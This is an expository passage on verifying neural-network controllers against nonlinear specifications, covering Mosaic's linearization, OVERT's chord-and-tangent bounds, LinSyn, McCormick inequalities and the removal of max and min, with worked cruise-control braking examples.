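An atom that occurs in only one polarity needs only one approximation for a proof. Logicians call a variable pure if all its occurrences have the same polarity. *A Variable Occurrence-Centric Framework for Inconsistency Handling (Extended Version)* (2024) states that a formula that is true under some assignment stays true if a purely positive variable is switched to true, or a purely negative one to false. Overapproximation can only switch an atom from false to true, and underapproximation only from true to false, so a true formula stays true when a purely positive atom is overapproximated or a purely negative one is underapproximated.

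In the braking query, both atoms are pure, so the assumption needs only the tangent and the requirement only the chord. A tool that could produce only lower bounds on squares still could not prove the property, because the same function appears in opposite roles in the two atoms.

Many image-classification properties are simpler because their assumption, a box around a photograph, is already linear. If the only nonlinear atom is in the requirement and is not negated there, an underapproximation of that atom is enough. If instead the set of inputs is nonlinear and the requirement is linear, an overapproximation of the input set is enough.

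An atom that occurs in both polarities needs both approximations. The rule with two cases, given above, becomes

(a⁺ and F) or (not a⁻ and G)

where a is the braking condition. Using a⁺ in both places would lose solutions of the second case, and using a⁻ in both would lose solutions of the first. Even a pure atom needs the second approximation if the verifier is also to find real counterexamples by the dual rule.

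### Adding approximations without replacing the atom

Choosing the direction by hand is manageable for two atoms. The queries for airborne collision avoidance by Teuber and colleagues have up to 112 distinct atoms and up to nine levels of nesting. Their algorithm for nonlinear queries, Mosaic, avoids the choice. Its first step, LINEARIZE, leaves every nonlinear atom a in the query and joins two implications to the query with "and":

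(a → a⁺) and (a⁻ → a)

The arrow means "implies". The definition of LINEARIZE requires every solution of the original query to lie in the range R on which the approximations are valid.

That requirement ensures that the original and new queries have the same solutions. Any solution of the original query lies in R, where both implications are true, so it also satisfies the new query. Conversely, any solution of the new query satisfies the original, because the new query only adds constraints.

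This may look like wasted effort, since the implications add no information about the real numbers. They do add information for a solver that cannot interpret the square. Mosaic uses a SAT solver, a program that handles only true-or-false variables, to split the query into cases. To this program, a, a⁺ and a⁻ are three unrelated variables with eight possible combinations of truth values. The implications rule out half of them. The remaining four fall into three regions, which linear constraints alone can describe:

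| Linear constraints | Distances at v = 60 | Truth of a |
|---|---|---|
| a⁻ and a⁺ both true | p ≥ 30 | True |
| a⁻ false, a⁺ true | 17.5 ≤ p < 30 | True or false |
| a⁻ and a⁺ both false | p < 17.5 | False |

After the split, each case is a conjunction of atoms and negated atoms. Mosaic drops the nonlinear ones and passes the rest to a standard verifier. This is sound because dropping part of a conjunction can only add solutions. In the first and third regions, no information about a is lost, since the linear constraints already determine whether a is true. In the strip between the bounds, the remaining linear constraints do not distinguish states in which the car can stop from those in which it cannot.

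This gives the replacement rule without counting negations. If a case contains a, the first implication forces a⁺ to be true, so a⁺ remains after a is removed. If a case contains "not a", the second implication forces a⁻ to be false, so "not a⁻" remains. At a speed of 60, a⁺ is p ≥ 17.5 and "not a⁻" is p < 30.

The method would still be sound without one of the implications. If LINEARIZE added only the first, dropping "not a" would leave no constraint on the distance. The verifier would then have to consider many more points, and Teuber and colleagues observe that omitting the nonlinear atoms without any approximation leads to many spurious counterexamples. Adding a false implication, such as "if p ≥ v²/200 then p ≥ v/2", would be much worse, because it would silently delete every state between the curve and the chord, including the start at 23.8 that led to a real violation.

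Mosaic also keeps the dropped nonlinear atoms alongside each linear query. It uses them later to check whether a candidate counterexample is real.

### Searching the strip between the bounds only once

LINEARIZE could instead run separately for each case of a query. For the rule with two cases, one search would cover the region where a⁺ holds, with condition F on the outputs, and the other would cover the region where a⁻ fails, with condition G. At a speed of 60, the first search covers p ≥ 17.5 and the second covers p < 30, so they overlap at distances from 17.5 to 30. Over the whole range, with p from 0 to 100, this overlap is the strip between the tangent and the chord, which takes up about 11% of the area.

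The overlap adds a lot of computation because many verifiers first determine which outputs a network can produce from a region of inputs, and only then compare them with the unsafe outputs. The first step takes most of the work, and the verifier would do it twice for the same inputs. The repetition multiplies with several nonlinear atoms, so where the strips of ten atoms overlap, separate searches could visit the same states up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times.

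Teuber and colleagues therefore use one approximation of each atom for the whole query. The three regions in the table above are adjacent but have no points in common. In the strip, the verifier computes the possible outputs once and checks them against "F or G". The paper proves that no two of the resulting input regions overlap, a property it calls flatness.

With the coarsest approximation, Mosaic produces 20 linear queries for cruise control. Verifying each feasible combination of input and output conditions separately would have required 86. In one collision-avoidance scenario, Mosaic produces 19,000 queries, compared with about 66,700 if each feasible combination were verified separately. The logical structure alone would allow 39 trillion combinations. These figures describe the whole method of grouping output conditions by input region, so they don't isolate how much the shared approximation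 contributes.

A shared approximation is less precise because it must be valid on the full range. The chord for speeds from 0 to 100 lies up to 12.5 above the curve, while a chord for only speeds from 50 to 60 lies at most 0.125 above it. A shared approximation can gain some of this accuracy by using several line segments, but each additional segment creates more regions to search.

### A test with the assumption underapproximated

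An experiment by Teuber and colleagues shows what can happen when a tool requires its users to approximate in the wrong direction. They wanted to compare their own tool with NNV, which analyses a network together with the physical system it controls over a limited time. To get a guarantee without a time limit from NNV, they tried to prove that no trajectory starting inside the cruise-control invariant leaves it during one control period, which would mean that the car never leaves it.

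NNV accepts no nonlinear constraints, so using it requires approximating the invariant p ≥ v²/200. Because the invariant is an assumption here, the replacement rule calls for an overapproximation. But any inexact overapproximation admits states from which no controller can succeed. For example, at a speed of 60, the tangent admits a distance of 17.5. Even after full braking for 0.1 time units, the car is at distance 12 with a speed of 50, where it needs 12.5. The weakened query therefore has a solution for every network, even a perfect one, so overapproximation, though sound, can never produce a proof here.

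That left underapproximation, which divided the distances into stripes of width σ and, in each stripe, discarded all closing speeds within ε of the highest speed that the invariant allows. NNV could not prove anything unless ε was greater than zero. A third parameter, ρ, set the length of the line segments that approximate the boundary of the unsafe states.

With σ = 0.25, ε = 5 and ρ = 1, the test reported a retrained network as verified for distances between 2 and 3. It reported the same for the network before retraining, which had known concrete counterexamples. About 3% of that network's inputs led to unsafe actions, some of which demonstrably ended in a crash. The result was correct for the retrained network, which the paper's own tool had proved safe except at distances below about 0.08. However, the test result was not evidence of that network's safety, because the test gave the same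 result for the unsafe network.

An example shows how the test can miss such an error. At a distance of 2, the invariant allows closing speeds up to 20, so a margin of 5 excludes speeds above 15 from the test. Consider a controller that brakes at half strength, with a = −50, whenever the distance is 2. From a speed of 15, the car slows to 10 in one period and the gap shrinks to 0.75, which is safe because the car needs only 0.5. From a speed of 18, it slows to 13 and the gap shrinks to 0.45, but it needs 0.845. Full braking would have left a gap of 0.7, where 0.32 is enough. Half-strength braking becomes unsafe at a speed of about 16.2, which the test excludes.

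The states nearest the boundary of an invariant leave a controller the least room for error. Teuber and colleagues point out that removing them removes the inputs on which unsafe behaviour is most likely. They report this outcome for only one combination of settings and attribute it partly to the coarseness of the approximation. A smaller ε would leave fewer states unchecked, but no positive ε would make the result a proof for the whole invariant. NNV's calculations are also not at fault, since they concern only the states it received.

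Mosaic's linear queries also admit states just outside the invariant. But the full query still includes p ≥ v²/200, so a later exact check can reject a start at distance 17.5 and speed 60.

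## Linear bounds for functions of one variable

The chord and the tangent in the braking example come from a construction that works for any smooth function of one variable. Sidrane and colleagues break a longer formula into small equations and use this construction in OVERT to bound each one. The construction requires the function's derivative and the points where its graph switches between bending upwards and bending downwards.

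### Chords and tangents

A function is convex on an interval if its slope never decreases there (e.g. v²/200) and concave if its slope never increases (e.g. the square root). The construction starts by splitting the range at the inflection points, where the curvature changes sign, so that the function is either convex or concave on each part.

On a convex part, the chord is an upper bound. The chord minus the function is zero at both ends and its slope never increases, so it is never negative in between. Any tangent is a lower bound. If the tangent touches the curve at t, the curve's slope is at most the tangent's to the left of t and at least the tangent's to the right. The function minus the tangent therefore never increases before t and never decreases after it, so its minimum is its value at t, which is zero. On a concave part, the chord is a lower bound and any tangent is an upper bound.

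A chord that spans an inflection point may cross the curve, so the range must be cut at inflection points. OVERT can compute the convex and concave parts of a fixed set of functions, including sines, exponentials, logarithms and powers. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane et al., 2025) cuts the range wherever the second derivative is zero. It finds these points with a root finder based on interval arithmetic, which, unlike ordinary numerical search, cannot miss a zero. Some cuts may be unnecessary, such as the one at 0 for x⁴, which is convex on both sides, but extra cuts do not invalidate the proof.

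### The best single tangent

Each convex part has one chord between its endpoints but infinitely many tangents. OVERT measures tightness by the area between the line and the curve, and the tangent at the midpoint minimizes that area.

For a convex function f on [a, b] with midpoint m, the tangent at m is the linear lower bound with the least area between it and the curve. The area under the curve is fixed, so the best lower bound is the line with the most area under it. That area is b − a times the line's height at m. No lower bound can be higher than f(m) at m, and the tangent reaches that height. Sidrane and colleagues prove the result for tangents, but this argument covers every line below the curve. The chord is the best upper bound, since any upper bound must be at least f(a) at a and f(b) at b, and the chord equals both.

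The best tangent can depend on how error is measured. The tangent parallel to the chord minimizes the largest vertical error. For eˣ on [0, 1], it touches the curve at about x = 0.541 and has a largest error of 0.212. The midpoint tangent has a larger maximum error, 0.245, but leaves about 2% less area between the line and the curve. For x², the two tangents are the same.

### The gap for a square

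Take x² on a piece [a, b] of width w = b − a, with midpoint m. The chord is (a + b)x − ab, and the midpoint tangent is (a + b)x − m². Their errors are

chord − x² = (x − a)(b − x)

x² − tangent = (x − m)²

Adding the two errors gives the gap between the lines:

chord − tangent = m² − ab = (b − a)²/4 = w²/4

The lines are parallel, so the gap between them is w²/4 everywhere on a piece of width w. The gap comes entirely from the chord's error at the midpoint and entirely from the tangent's error at the ends. It depends only on the width, so it is 25 on both [0, 10] and [1000, 1010].

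For v²/200 the gap is w²/800. On [0, 100] it is 12.5, the height of the band in the braking example. Two pieces of width 50 reduce it to 3.125, and n equal pieces reduce it to 12.5/n². A gap below 0.1 requires 12 pieces and a gap below 0.01 requires 36, so making the gap ten times smaller requires about three times as many pieces.

If a function's second derivative is at most M in absolute value on a piece of width w, the chord and the midpoint tangent each lie within Mw²/8 of the function on that piece. For sine, M is at most 1, so on a piece of width 0.1 neither error exceeds 0.00125.

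### Placing several segments

Splitting the interval into equal pieces is optimal for x² but not for most functions. OVERT places several chords by searching for breakpoints x₀ = a < x₁ < … < xₙ = b that minimise the total area between the chords and the curve.

Consider one breakpoint xᵢ and keep its neighbours fixed. Without it, a single long chord would run from xᵢ₋₁ to xᵢ₊₁. Adding it replaces the long chord with two short ones and removes a triangle of area from the bound. The area of the triangle is half the distance between the neighbours times the vertical distance from the long chord to the curve at xᵢ. That vertical distance is greatest where the curve runs parallel to the long chord, which gives OVERT's condition:

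f′(xᵢ) = (f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₋₁)) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁)

For x², the left side is 2xᵢ and the right side simplifies to xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ₋₁. Each breakpoint is therefore halfway between its neighbours, so the breakpoints are evenly spaced. For x³ on [0, 1] with two chords, the condition is 3x² = 1, which puts the breakpoint at about 0.577, nearer the end where the curve bends more. Compared with a breakpoint at 0.5, this reduces the area between the chords and the curve by about 8%.

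Each condition involves the neighbouring breakpoints, so OVERT uses a numerical routine to solve them all simultaneously. Sidrane and colleagues do not prove that the solution minimises the area, but report that it did in every case they observed.

When each piece uses the tangent at its midpoint, the optimal dividing points are where neighbouring tangents meet. For a convex function, for example, both tangents are valid lower bounds, and the higher one is tighter. If they crossed away from the dividing point, the bound would follow the lower tangent between the crossing and the dividing point. Two tangents to x² cross halfway between the points where they touch it, so equal pieces also satisfy this condition.

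OVERT keeps its bounds continuous at inflection points by requiring every bound to meet the function at the ends of each convex or concave part. This makes the bounds somewhat looser, because the outermost tangents touch the curve at the ends of their pieces rather than at the midpoints. For a square, n tangents are then only as tight as n − 1 unrestricted ones. With two segments, the lower bound on v²/200 is max(0, v − 50), which is 12.5 too low at a speed of 50, the same largest error as a single midpoint tangent. Adding a third segment to OVERT's bound reduces its largest error to 3.125.

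A numerical routine finds the breakpoints only approximately, but errors in their placement loosen the bounds but don't invalidate them, because any chord between two points of a convex curve is an upper bound on that piece. If the routine put the breakpoint for v²/200 at 40 instead of 50, the chords would be up to 2 and 4.5 too high instead of 3.125 each. Misplaced tangents may not meet at the dividing point. For a lower bound, OVERT then joins them at the smaller of their two heights there, which can only lower the bound. The heights themselves must be right, so OVERT moves both bounds slightly away from the curve to allow for rounding.

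### A range with an inflection point

The function tanh is S-shaped and rises from −1 to 1. It is convex below 0 and concave above. On the range from −π/2 to π/2, OVERT cuts it at 0 and, in an example by Sidrane and colleagues, uses two segments on each side. The upper bound connects these points:

| x | −1.571 | −0.767 | 0 | 0.794 | 1.571 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | −0.917 | −0.645 | 0 | 0.794 | 0.917 |
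| tanh x | −0.917 | −0.645 | 0 | 0.661 | 0.917 |

The upper bound consists of two chords to the left of 0. They meet at −0.767, where the slope of tanh is 0.584, the same as the slope of the long chord from −1.571 to 0, as the placement condition requires. The bound follows the tangents at 0 and 1.571 to the right of 0, and these cross at 0.794. The lower bound is the upper bound rotated by half a turn about the origin.

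Some verifiers allow only one upper and one lower line, so they cannot split the range at 0. The best line then depends on how far the range extends past the inflection point. Suppose the range starts at −1 and ends at u. The area under a line still depends only on its height at the midpoint of the range, so the best upper bound is the valid line that is lowest there.

| Right end u | Upper line with the least area |
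|---|---|
| Up to 0.458 | The chord from −1 to u |
| From 0.458 to 1.917 | The line from the curve's left end that touches the curve at 0.458 |
| Above 1.917 | The tangent at the midpoint of the range |

The chord remains valid after the range crosses 0, up to u = 0.458, where it is tangent to the curve. For any larger u, part of the curve would lie above the chord. Once u passes 1.917, the midpoint of the range is greater than 0.458, and the tangent at the midpoint is valid on the whole range.

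Widening the input range in both directions makes a single pair of linear bounds on tanh much looser. On [−1, 1], the best upper line is 0.816x + 0.055 and the best lower line is 0.816x − 0.055, a gap of 0.11. The gap is 0.65 on [−3, 3] and 1.31 on [−10, 10]. As the range grows, the gap approaches 2, the distance between the trivial bounds −1 and 1.

Like the chord in the braking example, the old lines fail outside their range. At x = −3, the upper line for [−1, 1] is at −2.39, far below tanh(−3) = −0.995.

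### Writing several segments as constraints

The two chords for v²/200, with a breakpoint at 50, form the upper bound

U(v) = max(v/4, 3v/4 − 25)

At a speed of 60, this bound requires a distance of 20. The single chord required 30, and the car needs 18. The underapproximation p ≥ U(v) is the conjunction of linear atoms "p ≥ v/4 and p ≥ 3v/4 − 25", so it adds no cases to the query. But the braking query negates the requirement, and p′ < U(v′) means "p′ < v′/4 or p′ < 3v′/4 − 25", so each additional chord adds a case. The assumption p ≥ v²/200 needs a lower bound made of tangents, which is also a maximum of lines, so it can have many segments without adding cases.

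A bound on a function with an inflection point is neither a maximum nor a minimum of lines, so OVERT writes it as a sum of hat-shaped functions, one for each breakpoint. Each hat equals 1 at its own breakpoint and 0 at all others, and OVERT multiplies it by the height of the bound at its own breakpoint. The hat for the breakpoint at 50 is max(0, min(v/50, 2 − v/50)).

Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, prove that a weighted sum of ReLUs can represent any continuous piecewise linear function of one variable. For example,

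U(v) = 12.5 − ¼·max(0, 50 − v) + ¾·max(0, v − 50)

A verifier for ReLU networks can therefore treat the bound as a few additional neurons.

Another way is to use a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole values. Suppose that z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, and let b be a variable that must be 0 or 1. The following constraints then express y = max(0, z):

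y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·b, y ≤ z − l·(1 − b)

If b is 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0. If b is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z.

Akinwande and colleagues instead write each point as a weighted average of breakpoints. A speed of 60 is 80% of 50 plus 20% of 100, so the same weights give the height of the bound, 0.8 × 12.5 + 0.2 × 50 = 20. Binary variables allow nonzero weights only at the two ends of one segment. Without them, the solver could write 60 as 40% of 0 plus 60% of 100 and get 30, the height of the single chord. The basic version uses one binary variable per segment. A more compact version numbers the segments in binary, so eight segments need only three binary variables, but it uses more continuous variables.

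Adding segments may increase computation less than expected. Sidrane and colleagues used enough segments to keep the relative error below 2% in all their experiments, and found that solving times depended much more on the binary variables from the neural network than on those from the bounds.

### Guessing a line and shifting it

Finding every inflection point is inconvenient for a complicated formula. Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, avoid the need for it by guessing a line and then correcting it. For an upper bound, their method has four steps:

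1. Evaluate the function at evenly spaced points, and use a linear program to find the line with the least area under it that lies on or above the function at all of them.
2. Estimate how far the function rises above this line between the points, using a fast numerical optimiser that might miss the true maximum.
3. Shift the line up by the estimate plus a small margin.
4. Ask dReal, a solver based on the δ-weakening of Gao and colleagues, whether the function still exceeds the line anywhere. If dReal cannot rule this out, shift the line up by another 0.000001 and ask again.

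Only the last step has to be sound. dReal computes bounds on the violation over a whole interval and splits the interval when the result is inconclusive. Because dReal loosens the formula by δ, the gap between the line and the curve has to be a little more than δ for the check to succeed. Paulsen and Wang set δ to 10⁻⁷, so the bound is only very slightly looser.

The paper's example is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) on [−1, 3.5], sampled at −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75. The linear program should return the line through the curve's points at 0.25 and 1.5, which is about 0.204x + 0.511. The paper prints 0.104x + 0.649, but that line lies below the curve at two of the samples. Between 0.25 and 1.5, the curve rises above the correct line by up to 0.016, so shifting the line up by that amount gives 0.204x + 0.527, which touches the curve near 0.91. The best possible line is the tangent at the midpoint,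 1.25. The shifted line is only 0.005 higher than that tangent at the midpoint, even though it was computed from four samples.

The method bounds a formula as a whole, whereas older tools bound its parts separately and combine the results. Paulsen and Wang tested it on a network that recognises handwritten digits and uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. With their bounds, a verifier proved that small changes to the pixels could not alter the classification for 72% of the correctly classified test images, compared with 1% using the older approach. The run took 814 seconds instead of 359, since each of the network's 2,608 neurons needs its own pair of lines for each image.

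### Computing the shift for any slope

LinSyn's proof covers only the line that dReal has checked, so a verifier that wants to try another slope must repeat the check. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, reverse the procedure. They fix a slope m first and compute the smallest offset b that makes mx + b an upper bound:

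b = the maximum of f(x) − mx over the range

For any slope m, the line mx + b is an upper bound on f if b is the maximum of f(x) − mx over the range, and a lower bound if b is the minimum. The maximum and minimum can occur only at the ends of the range or where f′(x) = m, so if that equation has an explicit solution, a few evaluations are enough to find them.

The slope of v²/200 equals m at v = 100m, so the lower bound is mv − 50m². With m = 0.5, this is the midpoint tangent, v/2 − 12.5. For the upper bound, the maximum of v²/200 − mv is at one end of the interval, and m = 0.5 gives the chord. A slope of 0.6 gives 0.6v, which is valid but lies above the chord everywhere except at v = 0. Kern and colleagues prove that such steeper or flatter lines can be excluded in general, and restrict the search to slopes that occur on the boundary of the curve's convex hull.

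For functions such as GELU, where f′(x) = m has no explicit solution, Kern and colleagues need only an upper limit K on the function's steepness. Suppose the function has the value h at two points a distance d apart. Between them it cannot fall below h − Kd/2, because it would have to descend or climb back more steeply than K. An algorithm published by Piyavskii in 1972 repeatedly evaluates the function where this lower bound is lowest, until the bound is close to an actual value of the function. Kern and colleagues use an improved version once to enclose the function between piecewise linear bounds. For each new slope, they then find the offset by comparing values only at the ends of the segments.

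Kern and colleagues' results suggest that their shift alone is no tighter than LinSyn's. On digit-recognition networks with three different activation functions, both methods initially verified 72, 76 and 23 of 100 images. After Kern and colleagues adjusted the slopes to suit the network as a whole, their method verified 75, 76 and 32. For the GELU network, this raised the total running time from 647 to 5,794 seconds.

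### Breakpoints from a table of errors

Schwartz and colleagues also place several segments without knowing where a function is convex. They evaluate the function on a fine grid and choose the segments by dynamic programming. For each possible first segment, the algorithm takes the larger of that segment's error and the smallest error achievable on the rest of the range with one fewer segment. It then picks the first segment for which this larger error is smallest. A single run finds the smallest achievable error for every number of segments up to a chosen maximum, which helps when many functions have to share a limited number of segments.

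The result is a piecewise linear function through points on the curve, with an error that applies in both directions. For a square function, half of the resulting band is unnecessary because the curve never rises above its chords. For example, a single chord for v²/200 on [0, 100] has a maximum error of 12.5, so the band extends 12.5 above and below it. Using the chord as the upper bound and the midpoint tangent as the lower bound halves the height of the band.

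The grid also leaves a small gap in the proof, because the largest error may occur between two grid points. Schwartz and colleagues derive a correction but leave it out of their experiments, because they found it negligible in the cases they examined by hand. They used 1,000 grid points. For v²/200 on [0, 100], a grid of that size could underestimate the largest error by about 0.00001.

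## Linear bounds for products, compositions and maxima

Chords and tangents enclose functions of one variable, but formulas from physics usually join several variables through sums, products and nested functions.

### Breaking a formula into steps

Sidrane and colleagues illustrate OVERT's rewriting with sin(x² + y − log z), where x, y and z each lie between 1 and 2. OVERT introduces an auxiliary variable for the result of each operation:

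| Step | Range of the new variable | Linear? |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ = x² | 1 to 4 | No |
| v₂ = v₁ + y | 2 to 6 | Yes |
| v₃ = log z | 0 to 0.693 | No |
| v₄ = v₂ − v₃ | 1.307 to 6 | Yes |
| v₅ = sin v₄ | −1 to 1 | No |

OVERT keeps the linear steps as they are and bounds the others. With one line on each side, for example, v₁ = x² becomes

3x − 2.25 ≤ v₁ ≤ 3x − 2

These bounds require a range for every auxiliary variable. According to Sidrane's slides *Solving Difficult Reachability Problems in JuMP.jl*, these ranges come from interval arithmetic, which calculates with intervals instead of single numbers. For instance, adding [1, 4] and [1, 2] gives [2, 6]. The range of v₄ contains π, where the sine has an inflection point, so OVERT splits the range there.

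The auxiliary variables remain in the problem that the solver receives, which is convenient for non-monotonic functions like the sine. An upper bound on sin v₄ in terms of x, y and z alone would require substituting the upper bound on v₄ where the sine rises and the lower bound where it falls. If v₄ stays in the problem, the solver considers every value of v₄ that the constraints allow.

### Products through logarithms

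A product has two inputs, so chords and tangents don't apply to it directly. OVERT uses the identity

xy = exp(log x + log y)

which contains only a sum and functions of one variable. The identity requires x and y to be positive, so OVERT first shifts and rescales each of them to run from ξ to 1 + ξ, where ξ is a small positive number.

On the unit square, where x and y run from 0 to 1, no rescaling is necessary. With ξ = 0.1, let r = x + 0.1 and s = y + 0.1. Then

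xy = (r − 0.1)(s − 0.1) = rs − 0.1r − 0.1s + 0.01

Only rs is nonlinear, and OVERT writes it as exp(log r + log s).

Converting products into logarithms and exponentials makes the problem larger. The documentation of the public implementation, sisl's *OVERT.jl* (2021), shows the result for sin(x + y)·exp(z), which has auxiliary variables numbered up to 24 and bounds for five nonlinear functions. The sine and one exponential are in the original formula. Converting its single product adds two logarithms and another exponential.

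The bounds can also be loose. With one line on each side of each function, the method bounds xy between 0 and 0.80 at the centre of the unit square, where the true value is 0.25. A smaller ξ loosens the bounds further because the logarithm is very steep near zero. With ξ = 0.01, the upper bound rises to 0.86. Using more segments can make the bounds arbitrarily tight, but it also makes the problem larger.

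### The McCormick inequalities

Products also have simple linear bounds of their own, which McCormick published in 1976. Suppose x lies between a and b, and y between c and d. Then x − a, b − x, y − c and d − y are all at least 0. Multiplying a difference in x by a difference in y gives another number that is at least 0, and rearranging the result gives a bound on xy:

| At least 0 on the box | Bound on xy |
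|---|---|
| (x − a)(y − c) | xy ≥ cx + ay − ac |
| (b − x)(d − y) | xy ≥ dx + by − bd |
| (x − a)(d − y) | xy ≤ dx + ay − ad |
| (b − x)(y − c) | xy ≤ cx + by − bc |

On the unit square, the lower bounds on xy are 0 and x + y − 1, and the upper bounds are x and y. At the centre, (0.5, 0.5), these bounds give 0 ≤ xy ≤ 0.5.

No other linear bounds on the whole square are tighter at the centre, which lies halfway between each pair of opposite corners. The product is 0 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a linear lower bound is at most 0 at both corners and therefore at most 0 at the centre. The product is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), so a linear upper bound must be at least 0.5 at the centre. *Convex Hull Representations for Bounded Products of Variables* (2020) notes that on any box the four inequalities describe exactly the smallest convex set containing all the points (x, y, xy). For the unit square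 this set is a tetrahedron.

If the box has sides w₁ and w₂, the gap between the bounds is largest at the centre, where it is w₁w₂/2. Halving both sides therefore divides the largest gap by four, as halving the range does for x². The bounds are exact on the edges of the box. They are also exact if one variable can only be 0 or 1, as *Tightening McCormick Relaxations for Nonlinear Programs via Dynamic Multivariate Partitioning* (2016) points out. If x = 0, the inequalities force the product to be 0, and if x = 1, they force it to equal y.

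For a product of more than two variables, the same paper applies the inequalities repeatedly. It first bounds x₁x₂, then multiplies the result by x₃, and so on. The order in which the variables are grouped affects how tight the final bounds are.

Other constraints in a query sometimes rule out part of the box, and tighter bounds may then exist. Suppose the query on the unit square also requires x + y ≤ 1. Since xy is never more than (x + y)²/4, and x + y is at most 1, we get

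xy ≤ (x + y)/4

This gives the exact value, 0.25, at the centre. *On convex envelopes of bilinear terms over polygonal domains* (2026) proposes a general method of this kind. The method replaces the box with a smaller polygon that has only horizontal and vertical sides and still contains every point the constraints allow, then bounds the product over that polygon.

### How looseness accumulates

Bounds that are tight for each step can still be loose for the whole formula. Take x² − x for x between 0 and 1. Its values run from −0.25 to 0. Interval arithmetic treats x² and x as unrelated numbers between 0 and 1, so it gives a range of −1 to 1. The linear bounds x − 0.25 ≤ x² ≤ x retain the connection with x. Subtracting x from all three parts gives

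−0.25 ≤ x² − x ≤ 0

which is the exact range.

A range that is too wide also loosens the bounds on the next step. If the formula then squares x² − x, the chord and the midpoint tangent are 1 apart on the range from −1 to 1, but only about 0.016 apart on the exact range.

Linear bounds can lose the relationship between terms, however. Suppose a formula contains x² − x², and a tool bounds the two copies separately. Each copy may then lie anywhere from x − 0.25 to x, so the bounds allow a difference from −0.25 to 0.25, although the true difference is 0. If both copies shared one auxiliary variable, it would cancel. Sidrane and colleagues' rewriting procedure creates a new variable for each nonlinear function it processes, so merging identical terms beforehand helps.

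This is also a reason not to multiply out the braking query. The requirement contains v′²/200, where v′ = v + aT is the closing speed after the decision. With T = 0.1, multiplying out gives

v²/200 + va/1000 + a²/20,000

Let v run from 0 to 100 and a from −100 to 100. The gap between the linear bounds is 12.5 for the first term, up to 10 for the second and 0.5 for the third, for a total of up to 23. If v′ stays a single variable between 0 and 100, the gap is only 12.5, and there is no product to bound.

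Sums of products lose precision in the same way when the products share variables. At the centre of the unit cube, where x, y and z are all 0.5, the sum xy + yz + xz is 0.75. Adding the McCormick bounds for the three products places it between 0 and 1.5. But x + y + z − 1 is also a lower bound on the sum, and it gives 0.5 at the centre. (To see that it is valid, it is enough to check the cube's eight corners, because the difference between the two expressions is linear in each variable separately.)

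The best convex lower bound and concave upper bound at the centre are 0.5 and 1.5, so treating the products separately makes the gap 1.5 times as large as necessary. *Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull* (Boland, 2015) studies how large this factor can get. *Convexification of Bilinear Terms over Network Polytopes* (2023) reports that the bounds can become very poor as the number of products grows. *On the convexification of a bilinearly constrained set with a common variable* (2026) gives a valid inequality for a set defined by two constraints on products with a common variable. This inequality does not follow from the McCormick inequalities for each product.

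When functions are nested, errors in the bounds on an inner function carry over to the outer one. In the earlier example sin(x² + y − log z), with all three variables at 1.5 and one linear bound on each side, v₁ may lie anywhere from 2.25 to 2.5 and v₃ from 0.35 to 0.41, so v₄ lies between 3.34 and 3.65. Even if the sine were computed exactly, the result could then be anywhere between −0.49 and −0.20, while the true value is −0.20. A sine never makes an error larger, because its slope is at most 1 in magnitude, but an exponential has a slope of about 20 near 3 and makes a small error there about 20 times larger.

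In a control system, errors also accumulate over time. A simple method computes a box that contains all the states after one step, then uses this box as the starting set for the next step. The box usually includes states that the system cannot reach, and these are carried into the next step too. For example, suppose each step rotates the states by 45 degrees. If the starting set is a unit square, the box has sides of about 1.41 after one step and 2 after two steps. The true set after two steps is a unit square again, because it has rotated by 90 degrees. Sidrane and colleagues reduce this effect by keeping the constraints for several steps in one problem and computing a box only at the end. Since the problem grows with each step, they still compute a box from time to time.

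### Removing max and min

Teuber and colleagues use OVERT's bounds in Mosaic. Eliminating the auxiliary variables leaves piecewise linear functions containing max and min, which Mosaic still has to turn into linear atoms.

If a bound changes direction at a single value of one variable, Mosaic splits the atom into two cases. Suppose the atom is θ > 0, and the upper bound on θ is θ₁ for v above 50 and θ₂ for v up to 50. The overapproximation is

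(θ₁ > 0 and v > 50 − ε) or (θ₂ > 0 and v ≤ 50 + ε)

where ε is small. The overlap allows Mosaic to ignore other breakpoints very close to 50. It can only add points, which an overapproximation permits. In an underapproximation, an overlap could add points that violate the atom, so in general each case has to stop at the breakpoint or short of it.

When the pieces depend on several variables, Mosaic replaces the maximum of two linear functions f and g with a single linear upper bound:

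max(f, g) ≤ μf + (1 − μ)g + c

To find μ and c, let d₁ be the largest value of f − g on the box and d₂ the largest value of g − f. Both are positive, since otherwise one function would be at least as large as the other throughout the box and could replace the maximum. Mosaic requires the bound to be exact at the two points where these largest values occur.

At the point where f − g = d₁, the maximum is f, so μf + (1 − μ)g + c = f. Solving for c gives

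c = (1 − μ)(f − g) = (1 − μ)d₁

At the point where g − f = d₂, the maximum is g, and the same calculation gives c = μd₂. Setting the two expressions for c equal yields

μ = d₁/(d₁ + d₂) and c = d₁d₂/(d₁ + d₂)

For max(x, −x) on the range from −1 to 1, f − g is 2x, so d₁ and d₂ are both 2, which gives μ = 1/2 and c = 1. The terms in x cancel, leaving the constant 1 as the upper bound. This is correct because max(x, −x) is 1 at both ends of the range and smaller in between. The formula for c printed in the paper has a wrong index and would give 0 here, which is not an upper bound. The paper's two matching equations are correct.

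Since max(f, g) = g + max(0, f − g), the only nonlinear part is a ReLU applied to f − g, which ranges from −d₂ to d₁. The chord of the ReLU over this range is μ(f − g) + c, and adding g gives Mosaic's bound. The bound is valid because a ReLU is convex, so its chord never lies below it over this range. The error is largest where f = g, where it equals c.

This is also the linear upper bound with the smallest average error on the box. The average of a linear function over a box is its value at the centre, so the upper bound with the lowest value there has the smallest average error. Because f − g is linear, it is largest at one corner of the box and smallest at the opposite corner. The centre is halfway between these corners, so any linear upper bound's value there is at least the average of the maximum's values at the two corners. Mosaic's bound equals this average at the centre.

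A lower bound on max(f, g) is easier, because f and g are both already lower bounds. For a minimum, the upper bound is the easier one, since min(f, g) = −max(−f, −g). Mosaic repeats these replacements until no max or min is left.

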